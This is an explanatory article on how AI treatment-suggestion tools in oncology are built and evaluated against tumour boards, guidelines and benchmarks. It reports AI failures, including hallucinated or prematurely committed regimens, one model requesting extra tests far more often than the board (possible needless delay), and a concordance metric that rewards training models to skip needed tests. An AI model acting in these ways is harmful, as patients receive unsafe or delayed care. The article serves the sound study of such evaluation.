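# Clinical decision support systems in oncology: how AI treatment suggestions are tested, where they fail, and how far clinicians should rely on them

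## How cancer treatment is chosen and what the software adds

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, while the clinician makes the decision. In oncology, that decision is often which treatment to give. Some systems encode published guidelines as rules. Others predict how a patient will fare from the records of earlier patients, or recommend a dose of radiation. The newest are large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer questions in prose. A doctor can paste in a case and get back the name of a drug regimen. Doctors already base treatment decisions on laboratory findings, guidelines, specialist meetings and talks with the patient, and the software's advice is hard to judge without knowing how they decide without it.

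### From pathology report to prescription

A hypothetical patient, a 66-year-old piano teacher, has had a tumour removed from her colon, and scans show no spread to other organs. A pathologist reports how deep the tumour grew (T1 to T4) and how many lymph nodes contain cancer (N1 means one to three, N2 four or more). Hers is T3 N2, with cancer in five of the eighteen nodes examined. Because the cancer has spread to her lymph nodes but not to other organs, it is stage III. In *ASO Practice Guidelines Series*, a summary of American, European and Japanese guidance, Behman and Chang (2026) write that pathologists should examine at least 12 nodes, since a smaller sample can miss spread.

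The laboratory also tests the tumour for biomarkers, measurable features that guide treatment. Between 10 and 15% of colon cancers cannot repair a certain kind of error in their DNA (mismatch repair deficiency). In October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab, together with chemotherapy, for stage III tumours of this type, according to its maker, Genentech. In the trial behind the approval, 86.3% of patients on the combination were alive and free of disease at three years, compared with 76.2% on chemotherapy alone, according to HealthDay's *Addition of Atezolizumab to mFOLFOX6 Ups DFS* (2026). Severe side effects were also more common, affecting 84.1% of patients on the combination and 71.9% on chemotherapy alone. The piano teacher's tumour repairs its DNA normally, which a doctor could only know from the test result, so she stays on the usual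 treatment path.

The usual treatment after surgery is chemotherapy to kill any remaining cancer cells. The main drug is a fluoropyrimidine, either fluorouracil or its tablet form, capecitabine. Since 2004 oncologists have added a second drug, oxaliplatin. In three trials, adding oxaliplatin raised five-year disease-free survival by 6 to 7 percentage points. *Impact of tumor and node stages* translates this into about 15 patients treated for each additional patient who stays free of disease. The CAPOX regimen combines capecitabine tablets with oxaliplatin infusions. FOLFOX replaces the tablets with fluorouracil and folinic acid, and requires a pump and a long-term catheter.

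In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes the national guideline, *Colorectal cancer* (2020), which recommends three months of CAPOX as the first choice for everyone with stage III colon cancer. If that does not suit the patient, the doctor can offer FOLFOX for three to six months, or a fluoropyrimidine alone for six. The choice should be based on T and N stage, other illnesses, age, the patient's preferences and performance status (a short scale of how well someone manages daily life). In a 2006 appraisal of the drugs, NICE also asked patients and clinicians to choose together and to discuss how each drug is given.

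The piano teacher is fit enough to have oxaliplatin. She has had loose stools since the operation, which counts against CAPOX because it causes severe diarrhoea more often than FOLFOX does. But FOLFOX requires a pump, and she dislikes the idea of one. Both regimens contain oxaliplatin, which damages the nerves of the hands and feet more as the doses add up, and she would like to keep playing the piano.

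How long to treat her is the awkward part. The IDEA collaboration pooled six trials, with 12,834 patients, that compared three months of treatment with six. Its main measure was a hazard ratio: the rate of recurrence or death in the three-month group divided by the rate in the six-month group. To call three months "non-inferior", the investigators needed the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below 1.12. They got 1.07, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.15, so they missed. *Paradigm Shifts in Perioperative Management of Colorectal Cancer* gives the results by subgroup, and they pull apart:

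- With CAPOX the ratio was 0.95, and three months passed the test. With FOLFOX it was 1.16, and three months was worse.
- In low-risk disease (T1 to T3 with N1) the ratio was 1.01. In high-risk disease (T4 or N2, which includes the piano teacher) it was 1.12, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.23.

The European Society for Medical Oncology's *eUpdate Early Colon Cancer Treatment Recommendations* urges caution with results split by regimen or by risk group, because the trials did not assign CAPOX or FOLFOX at random and the risk groups came from a post hoc analysis.

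*Adjuvant Chemotherapy for Stage III Colon Cancer* reports that about 60% of high-risk patients and 80% of low-risk patients are alive and free of disease at three years. If the 60% reflects six months of treatment and the hazard ratio stays constant over time, a rough calculation for three months gives 0.60 to the power 1.12, or about 56%. The shorter course would therefore lower her chance of being alive and disease-free by about 4 percentage points (1 to 7, given the hazard ratio's confidence interval). It would also cut her risk of severe nerve damage on CAPOX from 8.9% to 2.6%, according to figures from Behman and Chang. For a low-risk patient, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.2 points, and few people would hesitate to choose three months.

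Her case goes to a tumour board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and others that recommends treatment for each patient. Boards can recommend different treatments for her without any of them being mistaken. An English board can follow NICE and recommend three months of CAPOX. *Three Versus 6 Months of Adjuvant Oxaliplatin-Fluoropyrimidine Chemotherapy for Colorectal Cancer*, which gives the final results of SCOT, one of the six trials, supports this choice. It reports five-year disease-free survival of 72.9% in both arms, among 6,088 patients. An American board would more likely recommend six months, because the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), like ESMO and the Japanese society, advises six for high-risk disease. In either country, the board could choose CAPOX or FOLFOX. No randomised trial has compared the two after surgery, and *Clinical factors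 related to severe enterocolitis after adjuvant CAPOX for colorectal cancer* says the choice depends on the doctor's preference, reimbursement, side effects and whether pumps are available.

Boards also face excessive caseloads, short meetings and decision fatigue, according to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026). These pressures are much of the argument for giving boards software.

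### Coded guideline pathways

The most transparent approach turns the guideline into a flow chart that a computer can follow. A user enters the patient's details in fixed fields, and the program checks them in order: colon or rectum, which stage, mismatch repair intact or not, T4 or N2, fit for oxaliplatin or not. Each branch ends in a recommendation, and the same entries always lead to the same one. Related systems store medical knowledge as rules, as a graph of linked facts or as a network of probabilities. IBM's Watson for Oncology combined an expert-curated knowledge base with software that reads text.

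A clinician can check nearly everything in a flow chart by comparing the entries with the patient's record and each branch with the guideline. Problems arise in cases the guideline doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues found that when tumour boards depart from these systems, the usual reasons are other illnesses, old age, unusual features of the tumour or a place in a clinical trial. Some cases can't be taken all the way through the chart because a needed fact is missing on the day of the meeting.

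Someone also has to choose which guideline to code. For the piano teacher, software built on NICE would return three months of CAPOX, and software built on NCCN would return six months of treatment. This choice affects concordance, the most common measure in the field, which is the share of cases in which the software's suggestion matches a reference decision, usually a tumour board's. Either program could score badly in the other country even if all its rules were coded correctly. Rules also go out of date. A pathway not updated since September 2026 has no branch for atezolizumab. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Structured exercise enters ESMO guidelines for colon cancer as recommended treatment* describes a structured exercise programme that ESMO added in January 2026, which a pathway from 2025 would also lack.

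Molecular tumour boards, which interpret a tumour's mutations and match them to drugs or trials, have their own decision support tools. Frederickx, Froyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the adoption of oncology decision support tools in Europe*, interviewed 13 providers of these tools. The tools take a list of genetic variants and produce a report of treatment options and matching trials. None of them used the patient's demographic data or earlier test results in the analysis behind the recommendations. The reports included references but did not always link them to a particular recommendation, so a doctor checking one sometimes has to go through the list by hand.

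### Models trained on past patients

A statistical model starts from records instead of rules. Its developers collect patients whose outcomes they know and fit the weights that best reproduce who relapsed and when. In the Cox model, a standard form for survival data, the chance of staying free of disease up to time *t* is

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where S₀(t) is the curve for a reference patient, each *x* is a fact about this patient (N2 or not, age, a blood marker) and each *b* is the weight of that fact. It is the piano teacher's sum again with more terms in the exponent. Out comes a percentage.

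A prognostic model forecasts a patient's outcome, but a doctor cannot conclude from a high risk of relapse alone that longer treatment would lower it. The doctor needs a predictive model, which forecasts how much a given treatment changes the outcome. Past records are a poor source for such forecasts because doctors had reasons for choosing each treatment and tended to give the harsher ones to fitter patients.

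Image-based models use pixels instead of hand-picked facts. A neural network takes a scan or a digitised slide of the tumour, and training adjusts its weights until its score separates the patients who relapsed from those who did not. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Cancer Therapeutic Decision-Making* (Elemento, Khozin and Sternberg, 2025) describes a common worry that medical AI models do well at the hospitals that supplied the training data and worse elsewhere.

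A clinician can verify the inputs to a small Cox model and redo the calculation, but nobody can do that for a model that reads slides. A hospital can check either kind for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred patients a 60% chance of staying free of disease, about sixty of them should do so. Calibration is a property of groups, so the piano teacher's own outcome would neither confirm nor refute her 60%.

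### Radiation doses by reinforcement learning

Radiotherapy is not part of the piano teacher's usual treatment, so the example here is a man with lung cancer who is halfway through a course of it. A higher daily dose might destroy the tumour, but it might also scar his lung.

Reinforcement learning handles this as a game that an algorithm plays many times against a simulator. Developers first build the simulator from past patients. It takes the patient's current state (scan measurements, blood markers, dose so far) and a proposed daily dose, and returns two probabilities, one for control of the tumour and one for serious lung damage. The developers then define a reward, for instance the chance of control multiplied by the chance of escaping damage. The algorithm tries doses on simulated patients and keeps a running estimate of the reward that each dose earns in each state. The finished policy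 picks the dose with the highest estimate. With made-up figures:

| Daily dose (gray) | Tumour control | Lung damage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 60% | 10% | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 |
| 2.5 | 70% | 20% | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |
| 3.0 | 76% | 35% | 0.76 × 0.65 = 0.49 |

The recommendation is 2.5 gray. ARCliDS, a research system for lung and liver cancer, works along these lines.

The doctor can compare the dose with the known limits for healthy organs and look at the two probabilities if the display includes them. The doctor cannot check what would have happened at 3.0 gray, because no patient receives both doses, and the simulator is least reliable for doses that doctors rarely gave. The reward also contains a value judgement, because it sets how bad a scarred lung is relative to a surviving tumour, and the patient had no part in that decision.

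### Language models

A language model does not need information entered in fixed fields. The doctor pastes in the clinic letter, the pathology report and a question, and the model generates an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Because the model was trained on vast amounts of writing, its answer about a colon cancer case is often sensible. But it contains no copy of the guideline that anyone can look up. Elemento and colleagues note that developers usually do not disclose their training data in full. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which version of a guideline the data included or how much it influenced the model compared with less reliable sources.

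When a model is used on its own, the clinician can check only its answer, against the record and what they already know. Asking for reasons is of limited help, because the model generates those too, and they may not describe how it reached the answer. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that the case record or the literature does not support, and Mathes, Ferber and colleagues stress in *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology* how hard such statements are to detect. A model can also fail without stating anything false. If the piano teacher's letter leaves out her mismatch repair result, the model may name a regimen when it should ask for the test.

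In retrieval, software splits guidelines into passages, finds those closest to the case and gives them to the model with the question, so that the answer can cite sources for the doctor to check. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the search could return the wrong passage and the answer would still look well supported. For example, NICE has almost identically worded recommendations for stage III colon cancer and stage III rectal cancer, but the rectal one covers only patients who had short-course radiotherapy or no treatment before surgery.

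An agent is a language model that works in several steps and calls tools. It might search a guideline, run a slide through an image model, calculate a risk, look for open trials and then write a recommendation from the results, so it can include the other families of software. The log of these steps gives a clinician more to check than a bare answer, but takes longer to read. If the agent misreads the N stage in the first step, the later steps become unreliable.

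### Three claims a tool has to establish

Before doctors can rely on this software, its makers have to show that its output is right, that doctors make better decisions with it than without it, and that patients do better as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because proving one does not prove the next.

Even the first is hard to define. "Right" has a clear meaning when the guideline gives one answer, but not in a case like the piano teacher's. There, a study that scores software against one board's decision will count a defensible alternative as an error.

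The second claim is about how doctors use the advice. Correct advice changes nothing if the doctor had already reached the same conclusion, or if the doctor rejects the advice, which is called under-reliance. The opposite failure, automation bias, is accepting a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong. A fairly accurate tool could therefore make decisions worse if doctors follow its rare errors and ignore it when they need help. Only an experiment that compares doctors with and without the tool can show whether it makes their decisions better or worse.

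Elemento and colleagues want randomised trials for the third claim, and in 2025 they found them exceedingly rare in oncology outside radiology. The piano teacher's case suggests one reason. Suppose a tool moved one high-risk patient in ten from three months of treatment to six, and each gained the 4 points estimated above. Disease-free survival across the high-risk group would rise by 0.4 points. IDEA's investigators had 12,834 patients and found three-year disease-free survival of 74.6% with the shorter course and 75.5% with the longer one, but still could not settle whether the shorter course was good enough. A trial of software in a few hospitals could not detect an effect as small as 0.4 points. Its investigators would have to measure outcomes on which the effect might be larger or appear sooner, such as severe side effects or emergency admissions during treatment.

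## Comparisons with tumour board decisions

The easiest way to check a model's treatment suggestions is to compare them with decisions already in a hospital's files. Tumour boards record what they recommend, so researchers can give a language model an old case without the recommendation and measure concordance, or how often the model names the same treatment as the board. A systematic review, *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, found 31 studies from 2023 to 2025, covering 3,845 patients. Of these studies, 29 compared models with real board decisions.

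*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026), from Baskent University in Ankara, is larger than most such studies. It covers 300 consecutive patients whom the hospital's board discussed between 2022 and 2025. The researchers put each case into a standard format and gave it to two Google models. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, also received the US National Cancer Institute's colorectal guidelines (about 85,000 tokens, or word pieces) in its prompt. MedGemma 27B, a model trained on medical text that a hospital can run on its own computers, received no guidelines. The researchers then sorted every recommendation into one of six categories, such as surgery, palliative chemotherapy or active surveillance. Gemini's category matched the board's in 85.0% of cases. MedGemma's matched in 70.3%, or 73.5% at a higher temperature,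 the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

Only Gemini had the guidelines, because the hospital's computers could not run MedGemma with that much text in the prompt. Nobody knows how MedGemma would have done with them, so this comparison cannot establish that general-purpose models are better than medical ones.

Other recent studies report concordance as low as 27%. A good part of the spread comes from how the researchers counted.

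### Agreement beyond chance

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 107 board decisions at a Korean hospital, all about cancers of the pancreas and bile ducts. A model's answer counted as a match if it gave the same broad type of treatment as the board (surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance or further tests), regardless of drug or dose. If a plan had several steps, only the earliest counted, so chemotherapy to shrink a tumour before an operation was recorded as chemotherapy.

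The board chose chemotherapy for 77 patients, surgery for 25 and something else for 5. A program that always recommended chemotherapy would therefore match the board in 77 of 107 cases, or 72%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The other term, pₑ, is the agreement to expect if the board and the model kept their usual proportions of each treatment but handed them out without regard to the patient. To get it, multiply the board's share of each category by the model's share, and add up the results. For the program that always says "chemotherapy":

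pₑ = (0.72 × 1) + (0.23 × 0) + (0.05 × 0) = 0.72

κ = (0.72 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give. The models' first answers compare with the one-word program as follows:

| | Matches out of 107 | Concordance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "chemotherapy" | 77 | 72.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 72.9% | 0.434 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 68.2% | 0.369 |
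| Gemini 3 Pro | 72 | 67.3% | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 48.6% | 0.115 |

Three of the four models matched the board less often than the one-word program, and GPT-4o beat it by one case. The models' kappas are still above zero because the models picked out some of the surgical patients, which the program never does. For GPT-4o, the published figures imply a pₑ of about 0.52, and (0.729 − 0.521) / (1 − 0.521) gives a kappa of 0.43. The models' answers therefore contain some signal, but "roughly 70% agreement" is a poor measure of how much.

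Kappa counts every disagreement equally, though, and missing a patient who could have an operation is worse than most. Jo and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score for each treatment. For surgery, it combines the share of the board's surgical patients that a model found with the share of the model's surgical recommendations that the board agreed with. A perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.52 for surgery and between 0.62 and 0.84 for chemotherapy. The highest chemotherapy score is no better than the one-word program's, which also works out at 0.84.

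*Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' treatment plans with a tumour board's for 151 newly diagnosed melanoma patients in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina. Four oncologists rated how far each model's plan agreed with the board's, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4. ChatGPT-5 Thinking averaged 3.30 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the lowest-rated model, averaged 3.04. These averages are less informative than they might be because the board had recommended surgery alone for 67.6% of the patients, and 45.7% had only one treatment option. The share of poor ratings (1 or 2) is a more useful measure of the models, at 6.5% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 20.7% for DeepSeek.

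Lower percentage agreement can also go with a higher kappa. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with the board in Aachen, Germany, on 50 cancers of the bile ducts and 50 of the liver itself. On the liver cancers, ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) agreed with the board in only 66% of cases, but kappa was 0.604, well above GPT-4o's figure in Korea. The Aachen board had used nine kinds of treatment across its patients, which makes agreement by chance less likely.

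Researchers often call kappa values of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these labels are only a convention. The Ankara study's kappa of 0.792 for Gemini is harder to interpret because it is weighted, meaning it gives partial credit for near misses. Partial credit makes sense for ordered categories, such as mild, moderate and severe, but it is unclear what would count as a near miss between surgery and surveillance.

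Results from a single run also depend partly on chance. Jo and colleagues gave each model every case four times, in separate sessions. Any two of GPT-4o's answers to the same case agreed 67.8% of the time on average, less often than its first answers agreed with the board. Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent, at 87.1%. When the researchers used each model's most frequent answer instead of its first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the board rose from 48.6% to 66.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-4o for first place. This comparison leaves out the five to ten cases per model with no single most frequent answer, which are probably among the harder ones. Palzer and colleagues asked each model only once per case, so part of the gap between their two models could be due to chance.

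### What a match can hide

Broad categories make agreement easier to reach. In the Ankara study, all chemotherapy given before or after surgery falls into one category. If the board had recommended three months of CAPOX for the piano teacher and the model six months of FOLFOX, the study would have counted this as a match, although the length of treatment was the hard part of her case. Two senior board members also reviewed the plans in more detail and could downgrade a plan to "partially concordant" for a difference in sequence or intensity. They rated 81.7% of Gemini's plans fully concordant.

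Agreement between AI and tumour boards tends to fall as the question gets more specific. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study in which ChatGPT and the board at a hospital in Hyderabad, India, assessed 106 patients in parallel. On a scale from 0 to 2, agreement averaged 1.74 on the intent of treatment and 1.40 on the choice of drugs. The drop was steeper in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a small prospective study of head and neck cancer. One model matched the board on curative or palliative intent in 16 of 17 patients, but on the first-line regimen in 6.

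Categories can also hide agreement. Jo and colleagues compare only the first treatment step, so they count a disagreement when the board recommends immediate surgery and the model suggests chemotherapy followed by surgery, although both plans include removing the tumour. They also count a match when the board recommends chemotherapy to make surgery possible and the model suggests chemotherapy with no surgery planned.

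Some definitions of a match are looser still. The Ankara researchers point out that in earlier studies of Watson for Oncology, a board's choice counted as a match even if the program listed it only "for consideration". Match percentages from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

A match rate also does not measure harm. The two senior members in Ankara judged whether each plan was safe, potentially risky or harmful, and they rated 83.7% of Gemini's plans safe. That leaves about 49 of 300 patients with a plan rated potentially risky or harmful. For MedGemma, the higher temperature raised full concordance from 57.0% to 62.3%, but the share of safe plans rose only from 62.3% to 62.7%. A developer who tuned the model for concordance would therefore have improved the match rate with almost no gain in safety.

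The safety raters did not know which model had produced each plan, but they belonged to the board whose decisions were used as the correct answers. They may therefore have rated departures from those decisions as riskier than an outsider would.

### When the board is the answer key

When a tumour board is wrong, a model that correctly disagrees with it is marked wrong. It is hard to say how often this happens, but boards do depart from guidelines. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, studied 30 patients in Brandenburg, Germany, who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or colorectal cancer. A surgical oncologist wrote down what the German guidelines recommended for each patient. The researchers gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 Thinking) the guidelines, ran every case three times and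 took the majority answer.

ChatGPT's recommendations fully followed the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases, as did the board's. Both did so in 17 cases. Of the other 13, only ChatGPT departed from the guidelines in four, only the board did in four, and both did in five.

If the two sets of departures were unrelated, about 2.7 cases would be expected to overlap (0.3 × 0.3 × 30). Krollmann and colleagues interpret the larger overlap as a sign that some cases are difficult or discretionary for anyone. This is plausible, since the guidelines left open the choice between further treatment and surveillance in six of the 14 major departures ChatGPT made across all 90 runs. But an overlap of five or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so 30 cases are too few to confirm this interpretation. ChatGPT and the board may also have recommended different things in cases where both departed from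 the guidelines.

Boards also disagree with each other. Jo and colleagues cite studies in which several boards reviewed the same pancreatic cancers and differed on whether a surgeon could remove the tumour. Babic and colleagues cite a sarcoma trial across 21 centres in which language models matched the most frequent board recommendation in only 20 to 60% of cases. In Jo and colleagues' own data, all four models disagreed with the board in 17 of the 107 cases. None of the 17 was among the 31 tumours that surgeons judged impossible to remove, where the choice is simpler. Disagreement by all four models was more likely when the board had recorded low confidence, although that finding is based on seven patients.

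Palzer and colleagues looked up what happened after some of the disagreements. The Aachen board had recommended surgery for four patients with bile duct cancer when ChatGPT either advised against it or wanted more tests first. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two of them, and both were still alive at the last follow-up. In the other two, surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove the tumour, and both patients have since died. Four patients are far too few to show whether the board's or ChatGPT's recommendations were better.

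The other model in Aachen, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the board's decision in 56% of the bile duct cancers, compared with 80% for ChatGPT. The main reason was that it recommended more tests in 22 of the 50 cases, while the board did so in 3. Nineteen of the 50 patients had no tissue sample confirming the cancer, so some of these requests may have been reasonable. Others may have meant needless delay, since experienced surgeons and radiologists sometimes have good reason to proceed to surgery based on the scans. Concordance scoring counts both kinds of request as errors. This gives developers who want a high score an incentive to train the model not to request tests, which encourages premature commitment, where the model recommends a treatment even though a fact needed for the choice is missing.

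The models may also have been trained on trials and guidelines that the board could not have read, because the Aachen cases are from 2022 and 2023 and the models are from 2026.

### Who prepared the case

Before a case reaches a tumour board, a radiologist has turned the scan into a report, a pathologist has named the tumour, and a doctor has decided which parts of the history to include. In most of these studies, the model receives the results of this work. A good score shows that it can choose a treatment from a well-prepared case, which is easier than choosing one from a patient's whole file.

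Preparing the case summaries can also put the model at a disadvantage. The summary contents that Jo and colleagues list are age, sex, scan and pathology findings and blood results, with no mention of performance status or other illnesses. A board would be unlikely to recommend major pancreatic surgery without knowing about these. Someone at the meeting has usually met the patient, too. Some mismatches may therefore arise because the model lacked information, and the concordance figure does not distinguish these from mismatches caused by bad reasoning.

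*Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues, 2026), a study from Split, Croatia, used material closer to ordinary records. The researchers gave the models the documents prepared for the board meeting, removing only the board's conclusion and identifying details. Some findings were not in date order, and 38 of the 100 patients had not finished staging. However, the models saw only written reports, not scans.

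### Survival of matched and mismatched patients

If tumour board decisions are an unreliable standard, researchers could instead check whether patients lived longer when their treatment happened to match the model's suggestion. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, using data on 13,614 patients from a Korean liver cancer registry, diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. They gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 a spreadsheet of patient data and the guidelines of the time, and asked for one treatment per patient. They then compared the suggestions with the treatments patients received, regardless of what a board may have advised. Concordance was low, between 26.8% and 32.7%.

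In early-stage liver cancer, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's suggestion died at a lower rate than other patients (hazard ratio 0.743, after adjustment for other differences between the groups). In advanced disease, the matched patients died at a higher rate (hazard ratio 1.650). Results for the other two models followed the same pattern. These results alone do not justify following the models in early liver cancer or doing the opposite of what they suggest in late liver cancer.

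There is a simpler explanation, and Yang and colleagues' own analysis of how doctors chose points to it. In early-stage patients, doctors avoided surgery and other curative treatments when the liver was weak. The models put more weight on the tumour. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model recommends surgery for 200 early-stage patients, half with good livers and half with poor ones. Suppose also that surgery makes no difference at all, and that 70% of patients with good livers and 40% of those with poor livers survive five years whatever happens. Doctors operate on 80 of the 100 good livers and 20 of the 100 poor ones:

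| | Good liver | Poor liver | Alive at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (had surgery) | 80 | 20 | 56 + 8 = 64 of 100 |
| Mismatched (no surgery) | 20 | 80 | 14 + 32 = 46 of 100 |

The matched patients do much better, although the treatment did nothing. Their livers were better to begin with. Statisticians call this confounding.

In advanced disease, the same mechanism has the opposite effect. Guidelines recommend drug treatment, but Korean doctors often treated the tumour directly in patients whose livers still worked well. These healthier patients were counted as mismatches, so matching the recommended treatment looks harmful.

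Yang and colleagues adjusted for differences that the registry recorded, which changed the results considerably. Before adjustment, the hazard ratios for ChatGPT were 0.626 in early disease and 2.271 in advanced disease. But the registry has no data on where in the liver a tumour sits or how close it is to major blood vessels, and surgeons rely on both when they decide whether to operate. We don't know how much of the remaining difference would remain after adjusting for these factors too. A comparison like this can suggest where doctors and models weigh things differently, but it can't show that following the model would have helped anyone.

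### Blinded grading by experts

Having experts grade the board's plan and the model's plan, without knowing which is which, is better than treating the board's decision as the answer key. The model then gets credit for a sensible alternative, and the board can lose marks for a bad decision. In the Hyderabad study, ChatGPT and the board partly agreed in 35 cases, all of which simple matching would have counted against ChatGPT. The assessors preferred ChatGPT's plan in 21 of those cases and the board's in 14.

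Blinding does not always achieve this. The melanoma raters in Tuzla did not know which model had written a plan, but their main task was to rate how far it agreed with the board's decision, so that decision was still treated as the correct answer.

Viculin and colleagues compared the tumour board's decisions for 100 lung cancer patients with plans from GPT-5-Thinking and DeepSeek-v3-r1. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals graded the decisions and plans on a scale from 1 to 5, with the labels removed. GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.90 in the first 50 cases, against 4.14 for the board, and 4.79 in the other 50, against 4.34. Both differences were statistically significant. GPT-5-Thinking's answers cost less than one US cent per case.

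This is the strongest result for language models among these comparisons, but the way the marks were combined makes it look stronger than it is. The graders gave the board one overall mark, but they marked the models separately on their advice about further scans, further pathology tests and treatment, and the researchers averaged the three. Both models scored close to 5 on scans and tests, which raised their averages. On treatment alone, GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.82 in the first 50 cases, clearly above the board's overall mark. In the other 50, it scored 4.46 against the board's 4.34, and the confidence intervals overlap. DeepSeek scored 4.20 on treatment in those cases, below the board.

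The two graders also disagreed about the board's decisions, giving the same grade in only 30.7% of cases before discussion (kappa 0.17). One grader's marks for the board averaged 4.26 and the other's 3.30, a wider gap than the one between GPT-5-Thinking and the board. They agreed on a single mark for each case through discussion, but this does not show that another pair of oncologists would have chosen the same marks.

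The blinding may also have failed. The prompt asked the models for a case summary, separate sections on diagnosis and treatment, points for discussion and references to guidelines, and GPT-5-Thinking wrote about 1,400 tokens per case. Busy boards rarely write in such detail, so the graders could probably guess which text came from a machine. Viculin and colleagues acknowledge that a long checklist may earn high marks on this kind of scale. It is less clear that it would help a team that already knows most of its contents.

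The decisions were split into two sets of 50 to test whether a board that was careless out of habit might do better if it knew it was being checked. The board made the first 50 before it knew of the study, and the other 50 after the researchers had told its members that their decisions would be compared with AI. Its mark rose from 4.14 to 4.34, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the true change could be anything from a slight decline to a gain of almost half a point. The two sets also involved different patients. The study therefore found no sign that knowing about the comparison improved the board's decisions, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

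A model can score well on average and still give dangerous advice. Viculin and colleagues reviewed every case in which a model scored 2 or less for treatment or usefulness, and found 3 for GPT-5-Thinking and 16 for DeepSeek. One plan recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot in a major vessel, without discussing the risk. In several other cases the staging was incomplete, and the model recommended aggressive treatment when it should have recommended a test to confirm the stage. The board never saw any of these plans. Grading the model and the board separately can't show whether an oncologist would have spotted the aneurysm problem or trusted a fluent page of advice with guideline references.

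## Benchmark tests built from guidelines and published cases

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, so researchers can give different models the same test. Researchers who write their own questions can include as many cases with an important fact missing as they like, to check whether a model detects the gap. Old tumour board decisions rarely allow this check. The Aachen board, for example, asked for more tests in only 3 of its 50 bile duct cases.

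Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on their Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark (ODBB), a set of 2,005 questions about cancer treatment. Of these, 1,586 come from NCCN guidelines and 419 from published case reports on colorectal cancer. The best model was strictly correct on 37.2% of the guideline questions. This result is hard to reconcile with the marks the lung oncologists gave GPT-5-Thinking in the Split study, but much of the difference comes from how the test works.

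### How a guideline becomes a test

Zhang, Li and colleagues turned the NCCN guidelines for 69 cancer types, as of March 2026, into test questions in eight steps. A ByteDance language model did five of the steps, including sorting the pages, drafting a map of the decision points and planning the questions, and ordinary code did the rest. Each question describes a patient at one decision point, and the correct answer is the next step in the guideline. Anyone can update the test by rerunning the process when NCCN publishes a new edition.

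For 1,337 of the guideline questions (84%), the expected answer is to ask for more information before treating. In 920 of these, the guideline allows more than one treatment and the choice depends on the patient. One of the paper's examples is the choice between CAPOX and FOLFOX for stage III colon cancer.

Each case-report question describes a patient with advanced or recurrent colorectal cancer, and the model suggests a regimen. The answer key is the regimen the patient's doctors gave.

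For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), oncologists read the records of 121 real lung cancer patients and traced each patient's path through the NCCN guideline. These cases are closer to practice than questions written by a model, but each one takes up a specialist's time.

### One question and three answers

A patient's colorectal cancer has spread, and the record gives no result for the RAS and BRAF genes. One option is an anti-EGFR drug such as cetuximab, which blocks a receptor that drives cancer cells to grow. If the tumour has a RAS mutation, the growth signal continues even when the receptor is blocked, so the patient would get the side effects with little chance of benefit. Some BRAF mutations also make these drugs less likely to work. The right next step is to test both genes.

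In ODBB, models answer in fixed fields, which include a decision, a next step and a list of any facts they need. The scorer is an ordinary program with no language model in it. It first checks whether the model was right to stop or proceed, and then checks the content:

| Answer | Stop or proceed | Content | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and test RAS and BRAF | Right | Lists both missing facts | Correct |
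| Start chemotherapy with cetuximab | Wrong | Asks for nothing | Incorrect, and counts as an unsafe commitment |
| Stop, because this needs a specialist | Right | Lists no missing fact | Partial |

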